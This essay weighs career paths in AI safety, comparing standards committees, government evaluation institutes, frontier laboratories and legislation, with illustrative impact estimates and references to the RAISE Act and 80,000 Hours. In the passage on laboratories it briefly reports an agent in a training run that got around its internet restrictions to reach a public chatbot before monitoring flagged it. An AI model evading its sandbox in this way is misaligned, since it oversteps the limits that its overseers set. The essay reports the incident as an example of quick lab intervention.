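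Perhaps no single evaluator was essential, because the model had several faults. Suppose three tests each had an independent 70% chance of exposing a problem serious enough to stop the release. Together they had a 97.3% chance of stopping it (1 − 0.3³). Without one of them the chance would still have been 91%, so its builder added about 6 percentage points. She would have added far more if hers had been the only test for the fault.

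OpenAI shelved the model, but according to Jackson, it said it would build later GPT-6 versions on the same base model while trying to correct the failures. The decision gave OpenAI time for repairs, and how much harm it prevents depends on whether they work.

A laboratory can act much faster than a standards committee. On 20 September 2026 an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. An engineer who helped the company stop such a run within ten minutes could reduce a real risk that week.

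Some internal tests can also block a model. OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra and similar models must pass before employees can use them. For the engineer's purpose, such a test is stronger than an outside recommendation, but it binds people inside the company only as long as management keeps it. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets the precautions for its riskiest models, is also an internal policy.

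Competition is the main reason to doubt that such rules will hold. Jackson notes that when OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, it lost a launch just before its developer conference and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. He thinks OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, since its rivals may choose differently. Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious, because a model that exceeds its instructions can drive customers away. An evaluator's findings probably have the most influence when acting on them would also protect the company's reputation.

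Her employer also decides which models she may test, can move her to another project, and may prevent her from publishing what she finds. In an article on AI governance careers written in about 2023, 80,000 Hours warned that people with strong connections to AI companies might find it difficult to conclude that development should slow down or stop. Her work could also help the company release a more capable model sooner, which would be beneficial if she had fixed the danger but harmful if she had fixed only the behaviour her tests could detect.

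An employee can resign and speak publicly, but usually only once at each company. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. President Trump made a series of policy changes afterwards, according to the Associated Press, but the resignation may not have caused them, because several companies had also disclosed alarming incidents in the same months.

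### Drafting a law

A law can bind companies that would ignore an institute's advice or a voluntary standard. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* says congressional committee staff tend to be more involved in writing legislation than staff who work for one legislator. 80,000 Hours thinks even fairly junior staff can have a large effect because politicians often defer to them on technical subjects, though one person rarely creates a policy alone.

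New York's RAISE Act shows how much a bill can change late in the process. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and the legislature agreed on amendments. These removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

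From January 2027, large developers will still have to publish how they manage severe risks and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. An engineer who had spent 2024 and 2025 working on the prohibition would have seen it pass both chambers and then be dropped. Someone who advised the governor's office during the final negotiation might have had more influence in a few weeks.

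A bill names its sponsors but not the staff, advocates and company lawyers who suggested its wording. That makes it hard to tell how many people drafted the RAISE Act, or what effect any one of them had. 80,000 Hours gives plausible reasons to think that staff matter, but does not measure how often their advice changes a law.

80,000 Hours considers state work less competitive than federal work and much quicker, which makes a two-year commitment more realistic. The main risk is that a federal law could override what a state has done. Even a law that passes can miss a danger that changes. Congress passed major laws on the opioid epidemic in 2016 and 2018 that mainly addressed prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because illegally produced fentanyl had become the larger problem.

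Mistakes in a law are harder to correct than mistakes in a research report or a company's policy. 80,000 Hours warns that someone working on AI policy could associate safety with one political party, reassure people about an uncontrolled risk, or suppress a technology that would have done a great deal of good. An engineer is probably most useful advising legislative drafters on whether a company could run the test they propose.

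### The four paths compared

The answers in this table are judgements based on the cases, and a particular vacancy could differ from all of them.

| | Standards committee | Government institute | Frontier laboratory | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What one person can change | A definition or clause | A test and what officials know about a model | A test, a safeguard or one company's release | A section of a bill |
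| How soon | Usually a year or more | Weeks or months | Hours to months | Months in some states, often years in Congress |
| How binding | Voluntary, with legal weight in the EU after citation | Usually advice to the developer | Binding on staff until management changes the rule | Binding on every company the law covers |
| Who would do the work otherwise | Perhaps nobody, if the request is unusual | Another applicant, though low pay may deter some | Probably a strong applicant or a colleague | Another staff member or adviser |
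| What can go wrong | The clause reaches few dangerous systems | Companies refuse access or politicians suppress results | A superficial repair speeds up a release | A bad rule proves hard to reverse |

The work that produces results fastest affects the fewest companies. Stopping a dangerous release at OpenAI would not stop Google from releasing a similar model, whereas a law or standard could apply to both. The engineer therefore has to decide how to divide her effort between a danger she can test for now and rules for models that do not exist yet.

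### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours recommends US government work on AI policy and says it "may be the best way" for someone well suited to it to have a social impact, though it describes its investigation as medium-depth. Most federal posts require US citizenship, many are partisan, and security clearances can take many months. 80,000 Hours generally advises against entering the civil service at a low level as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior post takes so long.

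80,000 Hours lists reviews of six AI careers on its website: governance and policy, technical safety research, building the field, information security, AI hardware, and work related to China. None of these reviews is devoted to standards work. The article from about 2023 also divided governance into six kinds of work, including government, industry, and outside auditing and evaluation. Standards work was not one of these categories, although it could reasonably fit under international coordination or industry work.

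The omission is weak evidence that standards work is less valuable. The charity may not have examined it closely, or may think too few jobs exist to justify a separate review. Writers who have recommended standards work, including Cihon and O'Keefe and colleagues, based their advice on how standards bodies work, not on a comparison with other careers.

These recommendations rest on judgement rather than measurement, and following them changes the situation they describe. If a thousand readers apply to institutes because an adviser recommends it, each applicant becomes easier to replace, while a committee that nobody recommends may stay short of people. So an adviser who ranks a path highly for the average reader may be wrong about the next applicant.

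The advice to move between kinds of work may be more useful than the ranking. 80,000 Hours suggested that people early in their careers build skills and contacts they can use when an opportunity appears, and test their fit through internships, fellowships or temporary jobs. A person with only two years has less room for this, because six months spent finding out that she dislikes government work would use up a quarter of her time.

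### An evaluation engineer with two years

Some invented figures can help the engineer compare her options. Suppose an institute tests 20 models in two years, and two have serious faults that its existing tests would miss but hers would find. The person the institute would otherwise have hired would have found one of the two. If developers change a release in response to half of the institute's findings, her counterfactual effect is

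(2 − 1) × 0.5 = 0.5 changed releases.

In a laboratory, she tests only ten models but sees more of how they work, and again finds two serious faults. More people are competing for the job and she has more colleagues, so without her the company would have found 1.4 of the two on average. It acts on 80% of such findings, which gives

(2 − 1.4) × 0.8 = 0.48 changed releases.

The estimates for the two jobs are almost equal. The laboratory is more likely to act on her results, but it is also more likely to have found the faults without her. The institute's estimate would fall to 0.25 if it lost access to half of the models, and the laboratory's would fall to 0.24 if its other staff would have found 1.7 of the two faults.

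For standards work, suppose she adds 5 percentage points to the chance that a standard for frontier models requires her test. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that laws or contracts make the standard binding on the leading developers. If both happen, the test will expose three serious faults that companies would otherwise have missed, and they will fix 80% of them before release. The expected effect is

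0.05 × 0.2 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.024 changed releases.

That is about a twentieth of the institute's figure, but a full-time job there might take 3,200 hours over two years, compared with 400 for the committee. If the job's effect were spread evenly over those hours, 400 of them would produce about 0.06 changed releases, two and a half times as many as the standards work. For an hour on the committee to be worth as much as an hour at the institute, she would have to add about 13 percentage points, instead of 5, to the chance of getting her test adopted.

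She cannot expect eight times the effect from spending 3,200 hours on standards, because the group meets only so often and can adopt her test only once. This is a strong reason for an engineer to take the full-time job and treat standards as a smaller commitment. The conclusion would change if she could get a central role drafting a frontier standard, or if the only jobs open to her would otherwise go to someone nearly as good.

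The model also leaves out when the benefits arrive. Finding a fault next month protects users of an existing AI model, while a standard may help with far more capable systems several years later. She should give the standard more credit if she expects the danger to grow, and less if she expects her test to become obsolete.

Before accepting an offer, she can check some of the model's assumptions. She can ask an institute which developers gave it access in the past six months and whether it may publish results. She can ask a laboratory whether a failed test automatically blocks a release and who can overrule the block. If the product team may ignore the result, she should lower the 80% figure considerably.

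### A standards veteran, a lawyer and a volunteer

The same model may produce a different result for someone who has spent years on committees. Suppose she can add 20 percentage points to the chance of adopting the test, because she knows the editor and can anticipate the objections. Her 400 hours would then produce about 0.1 changed releases, more than the engineer achieves in 400 hours at the institute. She would probably achieve less than the engineer on an institute's testing team, because she has never built an evaluation.

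She should probably stay in standards work but be willing to change projects. If the AI Act drafts she knows best are nearly finished, she may be more useful on the American framework for frontier risks, where the text is newer and closer to her concerns. An institute could also hire her to turn its methods into clauses. But experience can make it easy to overestimate her importance, so she should ask colleagues which of her past requests they would have made themselves.

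A lawyer has a stronger reason to consider legislation, especially in a state where a sponsor already has a bill. She can spot a definition that excludes the most dangerous models, or write a duty that a court can enforce. If no serious bill is moving, she may wait two years for an opportunity, and might do better to help an agency carry out a law that has already passed. 80,000 Hours argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas, and enforcing the RAISE Act's reporting duties will require people who can judge whether a company's report is complete.

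A lawyer could also be valuable inside a laboratory, where someone has to write the rule for acting on a test result. "Management will consider the result" would allow the release of a model that failed the test, which "no release without a passing result" would prohibit. She could help with similar wording on a standards committee, but she would need an engineer to tell her which requirements a company can test.

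Standards work compares much better for someone who can give only a day a week. Eight hours a week for 44 weeks is about 350 hours a year, or 700 over two years, which is enough to follow one document seriously. A job on an institute's testing team or a congressional committee is unlikely to fit into one day a week. The volunteer might otherwise do paid consulting or spend the time with her family, so standards work can be worth her time even if its effect is smaller than the engineer would need to justify it.

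If her free day is Friday and the working group meets on Tuesdays, she may be better off writing comments for an expert who can attend. She could also contribute code to a public evaluation tool, or explain to a legislator's staff why a proposed test would not work.

### When the paths combine

Combining paths works best when the same work is useful for both. Suppose the engineer takes the institute job and spends a tenth of her time, 320 hours over two years, proposing her test to a standards group. On the earlier figures, that time would have produced 0.05 changed releases at the institute. If the evidence from her testing raises her effect on the chance of adoption from 5 to 15 percentage points, the standards work adds about 0.07 changed releases. If her effect stays at 5 points, it adds only 0.024, and she should spend the time on testing instead.

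When she joins the committee also matters. If she joins on her first day, she may learn what evidence the members want before she designs the test, but she will have little to offer until the test has worked on several models. She could apply for access to the committee early, since this can take months, and wait until her second year before asking it to adopt anything.

Laws and standards can combine in a similar way. A law like the RAISE Act requires a company to publish its plan for managing severe risks, but a published plan can still be inadequate. A standard could describe what an adequate plan has to test, and an institute could check whether those tests find known faults. A lawyer, a standards expert and an engineer could each do one of these jobs without learning the other two.

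A laboratory employee can bring practical knowledge to a committee, but she may have to argue for a test that her employer would find expensive. Before joining, she should ask whether she may disagree publicly with the company. If she may not, an engineer at a safety institute could present the same test with fewer constraints, and the laboratory employee could help more by making sure her own company runs it.
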